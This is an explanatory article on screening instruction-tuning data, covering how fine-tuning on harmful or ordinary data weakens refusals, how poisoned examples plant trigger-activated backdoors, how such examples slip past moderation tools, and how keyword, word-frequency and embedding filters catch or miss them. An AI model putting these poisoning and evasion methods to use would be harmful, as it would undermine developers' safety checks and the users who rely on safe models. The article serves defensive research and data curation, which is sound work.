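# Screening instruction-tuning datasets for harmful, poisoned and off-task examples

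## What is screened, and how a filter is scored

A language model first learns to continue text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests by training it on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Each pair is called an example, and the full set is an instruction-tuning dataset. A model learns from bad examples as readily as from good ones, so developers screen datasets before training on them. Their filters range from lists of forbidden words to other language models, and all of them remove some good examples and let some bad ones through.

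### Examples and where they come from

In a simple example, the prompt asks how to report a lost bank card and the answer gives the steps in the bank's app. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, prescribes a text file with one example on each line, written as messages from a user and an assistant. A system message, a standing instruction on how the assistant should behave, often comes first. One sample in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* uses it to describe a factual but sarcastic chatbot named Marv. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answer more probable given the system message and the prompt. Because the model learns to produce the answer, a dangerous question followed by a refusal is a good example, and often a valuable one, while the same question followed by a helpful reply is a bad one. A filter that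 takes only the prompt as input cannot distinguish between them.

Instruction-tuning examples can come from hired writers, other models or records of real use. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a general-purpose set of about 15,000 examples. Alpaca, a Stanford dataset that appears alongside Dolly in much of the research, contains text that an OpenAI model generated. Companies also use model-generated text to train models for their own products. OpenAI's guide describes saving a large model's best answers and training a smaller, cheaper model on them. It also recommends historical and logged data, which for a firm with a working chatbot means conversations with real users.

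The last source is the customer. In fine-tuning as a service, a customer uploads a dataset, and the provider fine-tunes a model on it and hosts the result. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, notes that the provider is then wholly responsible for the safety of a model whose training data somebody else chose. Some providers screen the uploads. OpenAI, for example, scans uploaded images before training, according to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide. However, OpenAI is leaving this business. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft offered to keep fine-tuning two older OpenAI models for customers who moved to its Foundry platform, and anyone can fine-tune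 a model whose weights are public.

Nobody reads all of this material. *Xuanwu* (2026), which presents a model for moderating online content, started with about 8 million raw examples, judged full manual annotation too expensive, and used other models to check the data. From one batch of 840,000 examples, it kept a core of about 70,000.

### Four kinds of unwanted example

In an overtly harmful example, the answer obviously helps with something dangerous or abusive. For instance, a prompt asks for a cruel message to send to a classmate, and the answer supplies one.

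A poisoned example is one that someone planted to make the trained model behave as they want. Suppose that in a set of travel questions, every answer to a prompt that mentions a lighthouse recommends the same hotel chain. Each pair reads like ordinary advice, but the trained model may recommend that chain whenever a lighthouse comes up. The word "lighthouse" is then a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on the planted behaviour.

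Safety-degrading examples can occur in a dataset without anyone planting them. They look harmless, but training on them weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests. A prompt asking for picnic ideas, answered with a long numbered list, may be one. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked the Alpaca examples by expected damage, and long point-by-point answers made up more than half of the top thousand for each of the three models it tested. Whether an example is safety-degrading depends on what training on it does to a particular model, so identifying one requires a computation on that model or a training run, and reading the example is not enough.

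An off-task example does not serve the purpose of the training. A recipe for lentil soup is off-task in a dataset for a bank's assistant but suitable in one for a cooking assistant.

These kinds overlap only partly. The cruel message is overtly harmful and off-task for the bank, but a moderation model could learn from it if the answer labelled it as abuse. The planted hotel advice fits a travel assistant's task, and school arithmetic can be safety-degrading even though it is on-task for a maths tutor. A filter built for one kind therefore gives little protection against another. For example, a relevance test would let the hotel advice through, and a toxicity filter would let the soup example through.

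### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Much of the concern about safety-degrading data goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, both extensively trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on various small datasets. They then gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that received a 5.

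Ten overtly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than 20 cents. For Llama-2 the rate went from 0.3% to 50%. The more surprising result came from ordinary data. One pass over Alpaca took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over Dolly took it from 4.5% to 23.9%; Llama-2 ended at 16.1% and 12.1%, having started below 1%. (The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own system message.)

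Qi and colleagues also ran three moderation tools then in use over 100 overtly harmful examples. OpenAI's tool flagged 21 of the answers, Google's Perspective 17 and the open-source Detoxify 27, while a GPT-4 judge gave all 100 its top score for harm. Neither the tools nor the judge flagged any of ten other examples, which were written without toxic language, but training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3%.

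These models are old, but later work has found the same effect of ordinary data on newer ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on Dolly and Alpaca, five times each with different random seeds. Every tuned model complied with more of 440 unsafe requests than its original did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two further models after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though harmful data caused a larger loss. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful compliance in audio models rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%, but that peak came from harmless recordings the researchers had specially selected.

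A filter can help only if the damage depends on the training data and not just on the act of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues tested this by training one model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca prompts. It lost far less of its safety than when trained on the datasets' answers, so the content or format of those answers seems to matter most. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, found that after training on ordinary data, their model's internal states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model had become more inclined to comply with both. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise locates the fault on the output side, in the mechanism that produces refusals.

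The one clear exception is GPT-4o mini, which became slightly safer when Fraser and colleagues tuned it through OpenAI's own service, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards that the researchers could not inspect. The open models in these text studies are small, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results do not establish how much safety the largest current models would lose.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

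The first way to score a filter is to run it on a dataset whose examples are already correctly labeled good or bad, then count how many of each it removes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples are bad, and the filter removes 90% of the bad examples and 5% of the good ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good examples | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

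The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad examples that the filter removes, here 90 of 100, or 90%. OpenAI's moderation tool had a true positive rate of 21% on the harmful answers in the Qi study. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that the filter wrongly removes, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of removed examples that are bad, here 90 of 585 (90 bad and 495 good), or about 15%.

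Precision is that low because bad examples are rare, so 5% of the many good examples is more than 90% of the few bad ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 examples had been bad, the same filter would have removed 900 bad examples and 450 good ones, and its precision would have been 67%. With only 100 bad examples, and 90 of them still caught, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the removals to be correct. Accuracy is misleading here because the filter classifies 94.95% of the examples correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would score 99%.

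*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a test dataset built from HelpSteer, an ordinary Nvidia dataset, with 1% of the examples made adversarial. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself, including a passage musing about death. None of the examples it flagged in the test dataset were adversarial, so its precision and true positive rate were both zero.

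F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example it is about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays low if either component is low, so a filter cannot get a good F1 by removing everything. But F1 weights the two components equally, and a developer who considers missing one poisoned example worse than losing a hundred recipes should give the true positive rate more weight.

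Most filters give each example a score, and the developer chooses a threshold and removes the examples that score beyond it. A stricter threshold removes more of the bad examples but also more of the good ones, so a single pair of removal rates, one for bad examples and one for good, describes a filter at only one threshold. Some researchers instead remove a fixed share of the dataset, starting with the highest-scoring examples. This limits precision, the share of removed examples that are bad. If a dataset contains 100 bad examples and a researcher removes 2,000, precision cannot exceed 5%.

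### Training on what the filter keeps

Counting requires labels, and nobody has reliable labels for safety-degrading examples. The alternative is to train a model on the examples the filter keeps, then test it. One measurement is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the harmful or planted behaviour. Usually the prompts are harmful requests, and a second model judges whether each response is unsafe. The other measurement is usefulness, the model's score on the task it was trained for. Both are needed because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any safety test but be useless.

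Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 Alpaca examples, removed the 20% that their filter ranked as most dangerous, and trained Llama 3.1 on the rest. On DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, the original model had an attack success rate of 11%. Training on all 10,000 examples raised it to 61.75%, while training on the filtered 8,000 raised it to 32.5%, still nearly three times the original rate. The smaller dataset could account for some of the difference, since the comparison has no run with 2,000 examples removed at random. It is unlikely to account for much, because a rival filter that removed the same number left the rate at 58.25%. The section on scores computed from the model itself explains how such filters choose which examples to remove.

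Li and colleagues reported usefulness as well as safety. In one test on programming data, removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples brought Llama 3.1's attack success rate to 10.25%, against 14.5% for random selection, while scores on a coding test were nearly the same (62.8 against 62.5). On medical questions, two competing filters did worse than random selection, with attack success rates of 18% and 20.5% against 11%.

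A difference of a few points may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues found that the same model, trained on the same data for the same time, complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests depending on the random seed. Training is expensive, and many studies do it only once. Developers often publish neither kind of score. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that industry reports on a related practice, filtering pretraining data, omit how the filtering was evaluated.

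The two scores can disagree because counting weights all mistakes of a given type equally, even though some affect training more than others. The 10 bad examples left in the table may have little effect or a large one. Qi and colleagues needed only ten, although those ten were their whole dataset rather than a thousandth of it; a later section covers how few poisoned examples suffice in a large dataset. The 495 good examples lost may be near-duplicates, whose removal matters little. But if they are mostly refusals, which a filter sensitive to dangerous words tends to remove, the model could become less safe even though the false positive rate looks acceptable. The counting score also depends on how examples are labelled. Alpaca is almost entirely good by the standard of overt harm, so a filter that left it untouched would score very well on counting, yet training on the result would yield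 the 61.75% that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Conversely, a trained model can appear safe in testing even though its training data still contains bad examples. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a dataset that included poisoned examples. On their ordinary test prompts, the trained model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2%, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When they added the trigger from the poisoned examples to the same prompts, the rate was 63.3%.

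## Keyword lists and word-frequency tests

A keyword filter removes every example that contains a word or phrase on a list. It is easy to build and takes little compute to run, and it works best when the developer already knows what wording to look for. A word-frequency test compares how often each word occurs in the new dataset and in trusted text, so it can find a trigger that nobody thought to look for.

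### Building and applying a list

The developer first has to choose the words. *EGS* (2026), which describes a safety filter for educational chatbots, ranked candidate words by risk and tried keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, of which the top 5% gave the best F1. Experts then removed noisy terms and added missing ones, which left 350 terms. "Commit crimes" and "hate speech" both scored high for risk, but pupils also use them in harmless questions, such as what happens to teenagers who commit crimes or how hate speech differs from free speech. The final list therefore drops such terms or gives them less weight. EGS screens pupils' questions rather than training data, but a developer would build a list for training data in the same way.

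Other lists are written for a single dataset. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a separate list of 7 to 45 strings for each behaviour it studies. Its list for drunk driving includes "DUI" but also "car", "road" and "beer", because the researchers wanted to exclude even loosely related examples. The same list would remove many useful examples from a dataset for a travel assistant.

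The next step is to normalise the text, which means putting the examples and the list into the same form, usually lower case. Lower case is not always enough, because "can't" with a straight apostrophe in the list will not match "can’t" with a curly one in an example.

The developer then chooses a matching rule. Whole-word matching finds "kill" only as a separate word, while substring matching also finds it inside longer words. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on defending models against malicious fine-tuning, detects refusals in a model's answers by lower-case substring matching. Its list of six entries includes "sorry" and "it's important to", so a recipe containing "it's important to preheat the oven" would count as a refusal.

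The filter can search the prompt, the answer or both. One method in the *Mass Producing* paper removes an example if either part contains a listed string, and another checks only the answer. The developer also decides whether to delete matching examples or queue them for human review.

### A short list applied to eight examples

Suppose a filter converts each prompt and answer to lower case, then searches them for the whole words "kill", "bomb", "poison" and "steal". The table shows the filter's results on eight invented examples.

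| Prompt | Answer | Quality | Match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | Gives the command | Good | kill | Wrongly removed |
| How do I build a bomb? | Refuses | Good | bomb | Wrongly removed |
| Which houseplants can poison a cat? | Names several | Good | poison | Wrongly removed |
| How do I steal a parcel from a porch? | Gives a plan | Bad | steal | Correctly removed |
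| Write a message that will make my classmate cry. | Supplies a cruel one | Bad | None | Missed |
| How can I read my ex's email without her knowing? | Gives instructions | Bad | None | Missed |
| What does "skilled worker" mean on a visa form? | Explains the term | Good | None | Correctly kept |
| How long should I boil an egg? | Eight minutes | Good | None | Correctly kept |

The filter catches one of the three bad examples, a true positive rate of 33%. It also removes three of the five good ones, a false positive rate of 60%. Its precision is 25%, because only one of the four examples it removes is bad. A real dataset would contain far more harmless examples like the one about boiled eggs, so the false positive rate would be much lower, but the filter would make the same kinds of errors.

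Substring matching would wrongly flag one more example, because "skilled" contains "kill", but it would also catch "killing" and "bombs", which whole-word matching misses. A developer can avoid most of both kinds of error by keeping whole-word matching and adding the inflected forms to the list. Catching the cruel message is harder, because adding "cry" to the list would also remove advice to parents of newborn babies.

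Searching only the answers would probably avoid flagging the refusal, which need not repeat the word "bomb". It might also miss the theft example, since a plan for taking a parcel need not contain "steal". The search would still flag the Python answer because the command is called "kill".

If matches go to review, a reviewer would restore three of the four removed examples but would not catch the two missed ones, because only matches are reviewed. The amount of reading also grows with the dataset. If 2% of a million examples match, someone has to read 20,000.

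Wrongly removing the Python question can do more harm than losing one example. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word, and the usual remedy is to train them on harmless requests that contain such words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates 18 types of these requests, including figurative language, historical discussion and harmful themes in fiction. A keyword filter run on the finished dataset would delete many of the examples the researchers had added to correct these refusals.

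### What lists have removed from real datasets

In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) built an instruction-tuning dataset by having ChatGPT write questions and answers on 45 school and university subjects, then applied two filters. The first used string matching to find phrases such as "As an AI", which often open a refusal, and removed 1% to 2% of the examples. The second retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question, used a prompt to judge whether they were relevant to it, and dropped the example if they were not. The reported removal rate for this filter was about 40% to 50%, although two of the three before-and-after counts in the paper work out at 38%.

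The retrieval check looked for unclear or unsupported questions, which were presumably much more common in this dataset than stock refusals. The gap therefore doesn't show that the retrieval check was more accurate, and neither percentage measures how many removals were correct. The 1% to 2% figure does show that a list of fixed phrases removes very little from a dataset of mostly well-formed text. Deleting refusals makes sense for a set of textbook questions but not for a general assistant's data.

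Few studies measure how many bad examples a word list finds in instruction-tuning data. The closest recent ones test lists of refusal phrases on models' answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase list with human labels on 50 answers to harmful instructions. The list flagged no compliant answers but found only 36% of the refusals. A guard model, a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe, found 84% of the refusals and misclassified 12% of the compliant answers. *RULE* (2025) reports a much better result for its patterns, which agreed with human labels on more than 95% of sampled answers. Those answers came from models during one training procedure, so their refusals may have been worded more alike. A list can also miss many refusals and still have high agreement if most of the answers are not refusals.

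The larger studies of word lists all examine pretraining text, the web pages and other documents from which a model first learns to continue text. Their error rates cannot be applied to prompts and answers, but the errors have the same cause in both, because a single word determines whether a text is flagged, regardless of context.

*Deep Ignorance* built a keyword list from candidate terms in 15,231 papers on sensitive biology, using a language model to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The final list had 6,178 terms. On two test sets, its true positive rate was about 98%, but its precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other, so roughly half of what it removed was harmless. One reason is that the list could include a term if as few as 40% of its occurrences were in the sensitive papers, and it has expressions such as "immune complexes" that are common in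 ordinary medicine.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a hand-made keyword list to find text about AI systems in conflict with people. The researchers designed the list to catch all of 230 labelled documents of this kind while removing less than 10% of the training data. It also caught technical documents and essays on science, software, biology and military matters. Because the researchers used these 230 documents to design the list, its recall on them doesn't predict its recall on new text.

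### Whose text the lists remove

The best-known audit of a word list is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a study of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which is a collection of English web pages for pretraining. C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word on a list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this step. They grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

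The list also removed pages in some varieties of English more often than others. A classifier assigned each page to the variety it most resembled, and the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. They recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

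Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) also studied the same corpus in *Data Caricatures*. By their count, the list cut the number of African American Language documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a fall of 37%, while C4 as a whole shrank by about 8%. The exact figures are in doubt because three native speakers who read a sample found features of the dialect in only 23% of even the texts that the classifier assigned most confidently. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The direction of the effect is better supported, because a separate count of grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he running", showed that the list made every one rarer.

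Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters, including C4's list of obscene terms and a list of hate-speech terms, on newer web text. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each, identified mentions of people with entries in the Wikidata database, and counted how many of these mentions each filter removed. Their "postcolonial" group covers people with origins in formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

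| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of obscene terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Within each group of origin, both lists removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Nobody labelled the removed sentences as harmful or harmless, so these are not false positive rates. Part of the gap may reflect the lists' purpose, since the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Some matches are plainly mistakes, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech list. Mostly sexual words triggered one list's removals, while racist or misogynistic terms triggered the other's, so a developer who picks a list is also picking which harms to look for.

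### Finding suspicious words by their frequency

A list is no help against a trigger like "lighthouse", which no developer would think to forbid. A word-frequency test looks for words that are unexpectedly common. Linguists have long used the same comparison to find the typical vocabulary of a collection of texts, and Kilgarriff, in *Simple maths for keywords*, reduces it to the observation that a word is "twice as common here as there". The developer needs a reference set, here a collection of examples known to be clean. The formula in the manual of Sketch Engine, a program for analysing large collections of text, is:

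ratio = (rate in the new dataset + n) / (rate in the reference set + n)

Both rates are occurrences per million words, and n is a smoothing constant, usually 1. The filter flags every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a travel dataset of 2 million words contains "lighthouse" 240 times, a rate of 120 per million. A general reference set of 5 million words contains it 15 times, or 3 per million. The ratio is (120 + 1) / (3 + 1), which is about 30. With a threshold of 10, the filter flags every example that mentions a lighthouse. It may also flag the planted answers, since they repeat the hotel chain's name.

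Smoothing prevents rare words from dominating the results. If "Ushuaia" occurs 8 times in the travel dataset and never in the reference set, the plain ratio would divide by zero. With smoothing, the ratio is (4 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 5, and the word passes. Kilgarriff points out that a larger n favours common words.

The reference set matters more than the constant. "Ferry" might occur 300 times per million words in travel advice and 20 times in a reference set of general text, for a ratio of about 14. The filter would then remove the dataset's ferry timetables because they are about travel. If the reference set were clean travel advice, with a rate of 250, the ratio would fall to 1.2.

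Total counts can also mislead when one long answer repeats a word hundreds of times. Gries (2025) describes an alternative, which is to calculate the word's rate in each text separately and compare the rates between the two sets of texts. In a dataset, this would give less weight to a word concentrated in a single example and more to one spread across many.

### Tests against planted triggers

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) ran an early trial on instruction data in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a trigger switches on. Their defence assumes that the defender has the training data, that the trigger is a word or phrase, and that the model's answers fall into known classes. In their experiments, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative.

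The defence needs no clean reference set because it compares the classes with each other. It discards very common words such as "and", then divides each remaining word's share of the text in positive examples by its share in negative ones. The word's score is the logarithm of that ratio. In a second stage, the defender adds each of the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, to negative reviews and runs the trained model on the edited reviews. If one word turns most of the answers positive, it is probably a trigger. The defender then repeats the procedure with the classes reversed.

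The main test used 6,920 short reviews, with the trigger "Seriously" planted in 5% of the positive ones. The word occurred 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. It ranked first with a score of 2.71, meaning it was about 15 times as common in the positive class. "Powerful", an ordinary word of praise, was a close second at 2.34. The gap was wider in the second stage, where adding "seriously" made the model call 91% of the negative reviews positive, compared with 54% for "powerful". The reversed test produced no false detections.

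The defence did less well when the planted examples also carried the wrong label, because far fewer were needed to plant the behaviour and a few extra occurrences hardly change a word's rate. The trigger ranked 639th with 0.5% of the negative reviews poisoned and 149th with 1%, so a shortlist of 100 would have missed it both times. Raghuram and colleagues suggest testing more candidates, which is feasible when the model is small. Theirs had 80 million parameters, which was very small even for 2024.

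General assistants write free text, so there are usually no classes to compare, and later work returned to an outside reference set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used ordinary Alpaca examples as the reference. They treated any word missing from Alpaca as if it had occurred once, to avoid dividing by zero. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 5% of Dolly, their clean calibration set. The test stopped standard kinds of poisoning but not every kind. As a later section explains, models can learn unwanted behaviour from data that contains no telltale words. A trigger can also be a style of writing rather than a fixed word. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of poisoned models for testing defences, includes one triggered by prompts written in the style of young internet users.

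### Where exact matching works well

Keyword matching needs only a single pass through the text and no model, so a developer can run it on every dataset and every new version. The developer can also trace each removal to the word that matched. If a cooking dataset loses half its recipes, the developer can see that the list matched "kill" in advice on killing bacteria and correct it in a minute.

Others can also reproduce the results if the developer publishes both the list and the matching rule. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because its list was public, and Deas and colleagues could repeat the comparison four years later. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent developers do not release their filtering scripts, which rules out this kind of check.

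Lists are most dependable on text that repeats word for word, such as stock phrases like "As an AI" or known harmful passages copied from an older dataset. Exact matching is also useful after another method has found something. Once a frequency test has flagged "lighthouse", a search can collect every example that contains it, and a reviewer reading them side by side will notice that they all recommend the same hotel chain.

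## Similarity to trusted reference data

A keyword list misses examples that express a forbidden idea in other words. "How do I steal a parcel from a porch?" and "What's the best way to grab someone's delivery before they get home?" share few words, but a text encoder should give them similar embeddings. A text encoder is a model trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar embeddings, which are usually lists of several hundred numbers. A developer can embed every example in a new dataset and in a reference set, then remove the new examples that are too far from safe references or too near harmful ones.

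### Three scores

Most of these filters compare embeddings by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b, then adds the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings makes the result depend only on their directions. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and -1 for opposites. Some papers use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

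The simplest score compares an example x with the average of all n safe reference embeddings:

average score(x) = cos(x, m), where m = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

This takes one comparison per example. However, the average of a varied reference set may not resemble anything in it, just as the midpoint between Paris and New York is in the ocean. The neighbour score avoids this by using only the k reference examples most similar to x:

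neighbour score(x) = [cos(x, r₁) + … + cos(x, rₖ)] / k, where r₁ to rₖ are the k nearest references

A low value on either score means the example is unlike the safe data, so the filter removes it. If the reference set is harmful, the filter instead removes examples with high scores.

The contrast score looks for examples that have close neighbours in the new dataset but none in the clean reference set:

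contrast score(x) = neighbour score of x in the new dataset − neighbour score of x in the reference set

The first term leaves out x itself. A high value is suspicious because an attacker usually has to plant several similar examples to teach a model a behaviour. The idea is the same as in the word-frequency test, but applied to whole texts.

Comparing examples with their neighbours worked well on images before anyone tried it on instruction data. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks* reports detecting over 99% of the poisoned examples in tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A filter can check each photograph's class label, such as "frog", against the labels of its neighbours, but free-text answers have no such labels.

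### An example in which the scores disagree

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per text. The reference set has four safe examples, three about travel at (0, 1) and one recipe at (1, 0), so their average is (0.25, 0.75). The new dataset also has four examples, two of which are near-identical planted answers that recommend the same hotel chain. With k set to 1, the scores are:

| Example | Embedding | Average score | Neighbour score | Contrast score |
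|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for lentil soup | (0.96, -0.28) | 0.04 | 0.96 | -0.61 |
| Question about meals on trains | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.95 | 0.80 | -0.20 |
| Planted hotel advice | (-0.28, 0.96) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Planted hotel advice | (-0.28, 0.96) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

All of these embeddings have length 1 except the average, whose length is 0.79. The soup recipe's neighbour score is its similarity to the reference recipe, 0.96 × 1 + (-0.28) × 0, or 0.96. Its average score is (0.96 × 0.25 − 0.28 × 0.75) / 0.79, or 0.04.

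Each score ranks a different example worst. The average score would remove the soup recipe because three-quarters of the references are about travel, even though the reference set contains a very similar recipe. The neighbour score would remove the question about meals on trains, which falls between the two topics. Only the contrast score ranks the hotel advice worst, because the two planted answers are more similar to each other than to any reference.

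This works only because the attacker planted two examples. If there were only one, its nearest neighbour in the new dataset would be the question about meals on trains, with a similarity of 0.60, and its contrast score would fall to -0.36. The contrast score would also flag two harmless answers that a writer had based on the same template.

### What to embed and which encoder to use

A filter that embeds only the prompt cannot distinguish a refusal from an answer that gives dangerous instructions. Embedding only the answer can separate them, but a short answer means little without its prompt. For example, "1955" is a complete answer to a question about when the polio vaccine was developed, but it could also answer thousands of other questions. Embedding the prompt and answer together preserves the context, although a long answer can then outweigh a short prompt. Many encoders also ignore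 text beyond a fixed length, so a harmful passage at the end of a long answer may not affect the score.

A developer can compute all three versions and remove an example that fails any of them, but this produces more false positives and does not always help. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried anomaly detectors on prompts, answers and both, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The next section describes this test.

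The choice of encoder changes both which examples count as close and what a given distance means. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a text encoder put a harmless question about the 9/11 attackers at a cosine distance of 0.409 from the nearest harmful prompt. With one model's own audio encoder, the distances for all the questions in the same collection were between 0.014 and 0.038. A developer who applied a threshold suited to the text encoder to these distances would classify the whole collection as harmful.

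Such narrow ranges can arise when all the embeddings have a large part in common. For one audio encoder in the study, this common part made up more than 99.9% of each embedding's length, so any two recordings would have looked almost identical. To remove it, the researchers subtracted the average embedding from each one before computing similarities. This correction takes little compute and is worth trying when every pair of texts scores above 0.9. The scores still depend on the encoder, which *TraceGuard* (2026), a poison filter for sets of captioned images, lists as one of its limitations.

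### What goes into the reference set

A safe reference set has to cover the good material the developer expects, including its rarer topics. The worked example has only one reference recipe. Raising k from 1 to 4 would also compare the soup with the three travel references, and its neighbour score would drop from 0.96 to 0.03. Each topic therefore needs at least k references, or a filter will treat good examples of it as unlike the reference set. The same applies to languages and formats. If all the references are short paragraphs, a table may score badly because of its layout.

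A harmful reference set only helps detect the kinds of harm it contains. A set built from requests about weapons and drugs may not be close to an example that explains how to forge an invoice.

A safe reference set should include refusals of dangerous questions, since otherwise the filter may remove refusals from the new dataset. But including them can make harmful examples look safe. Suppose the set contains a refusal to explain how to get high on model glue. If the filter embeds only prompts, a new example that answers the same question with instructions will match it perfectly. Even if the filter embeds the answers too, the two examples may still look similar because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A developer could handle this by keeping refusals in a separate reference set and comparing only answers with it.

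### Why one study used 0.8 and another 0.60

No similarity score marks an example as safe in every dataset. Two studies from 2025 chose quite different thresholds for purposes other than removing harmful examples, and their reasons for choosing them are more useful than the numbers.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco's Foundation AI team built a chat model for cybersecurity. The team checked whether public instruction-tuning datasets contained questions from its planned tests, since a model that had seen the questions would get an inflated score. To do this, they embedded the training data and searched it for close matches to each test question.

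Similarity between security texts was "high by default" because the texts share a lot of terminology and the encoder had probably seen too little security writing to make fine distinctions within it. The search matched a request for an article on input validation to "How do you prevent SQL injection?", although one asks for an essay and the other for an explanation. The researchers first considered matches above 0.75, then raised the threshold to 0.8 and had a language-model judge check some of the matches.

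False matches remained common. The embedding search found matches in Alpaca for 166 of the 500 questions in CyberMetric-500 (33.2%), but the judge confirmed only 11 (2.2%). In Tülu 3, a larger dataset, the figures were 28% and 0.6%. The confirmed figures may be somewhat low because the judge did not check every match, but the gap is still striking, since the team estimates that only 168 of Alpaca's 52,002 prompts are about cybersecurity. When the overlap was real, the two methods nearly agreed. The Primus-Reasoning dataset was built from tasks in another security test, and for one part of that test the search found matches for 78.4% of the questions and the judge confirmed matches for 72.6%.

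A filter that removes examples close to harmful references would face the same difficulty in this field. Instructions for breaking into a server and a lesson on protecting one may well score above 0.8 in similarity, so the filter could remove the lesson the model is supposed to learn.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) filtered artificial user prompts by their similarity to real ones. The researchers, working at Apple, had generated a million prompts, half safe and half unsafe, to train a small guard model. Some did not resemble anything a real user would write. The researchers compared the artificial prompts with real ones from ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot, and plotted the similarities. Good artificial prompts mostly scored between 0.60 and 1, so they discarded everything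 below 0.60.

The guard model reached an F1 of 0.77 on ToxicChat when trained on the filtered prompts, compared with 0.55 when trained on all one million. The smaller dataset does not seem to explain the gain, because a run with 100,000 unfiltered prompts reached only 0.59. But the filter selected for realism, not safety, so unsafe prompts passed if they resembled real unsafe prompts. That is appropriate for training a guard model, which needs unsafe examples to learn what to flag. The embeddings also came from a small safety classifier rather than a general-purpose encoder, which is another reason not to copy the threshold.

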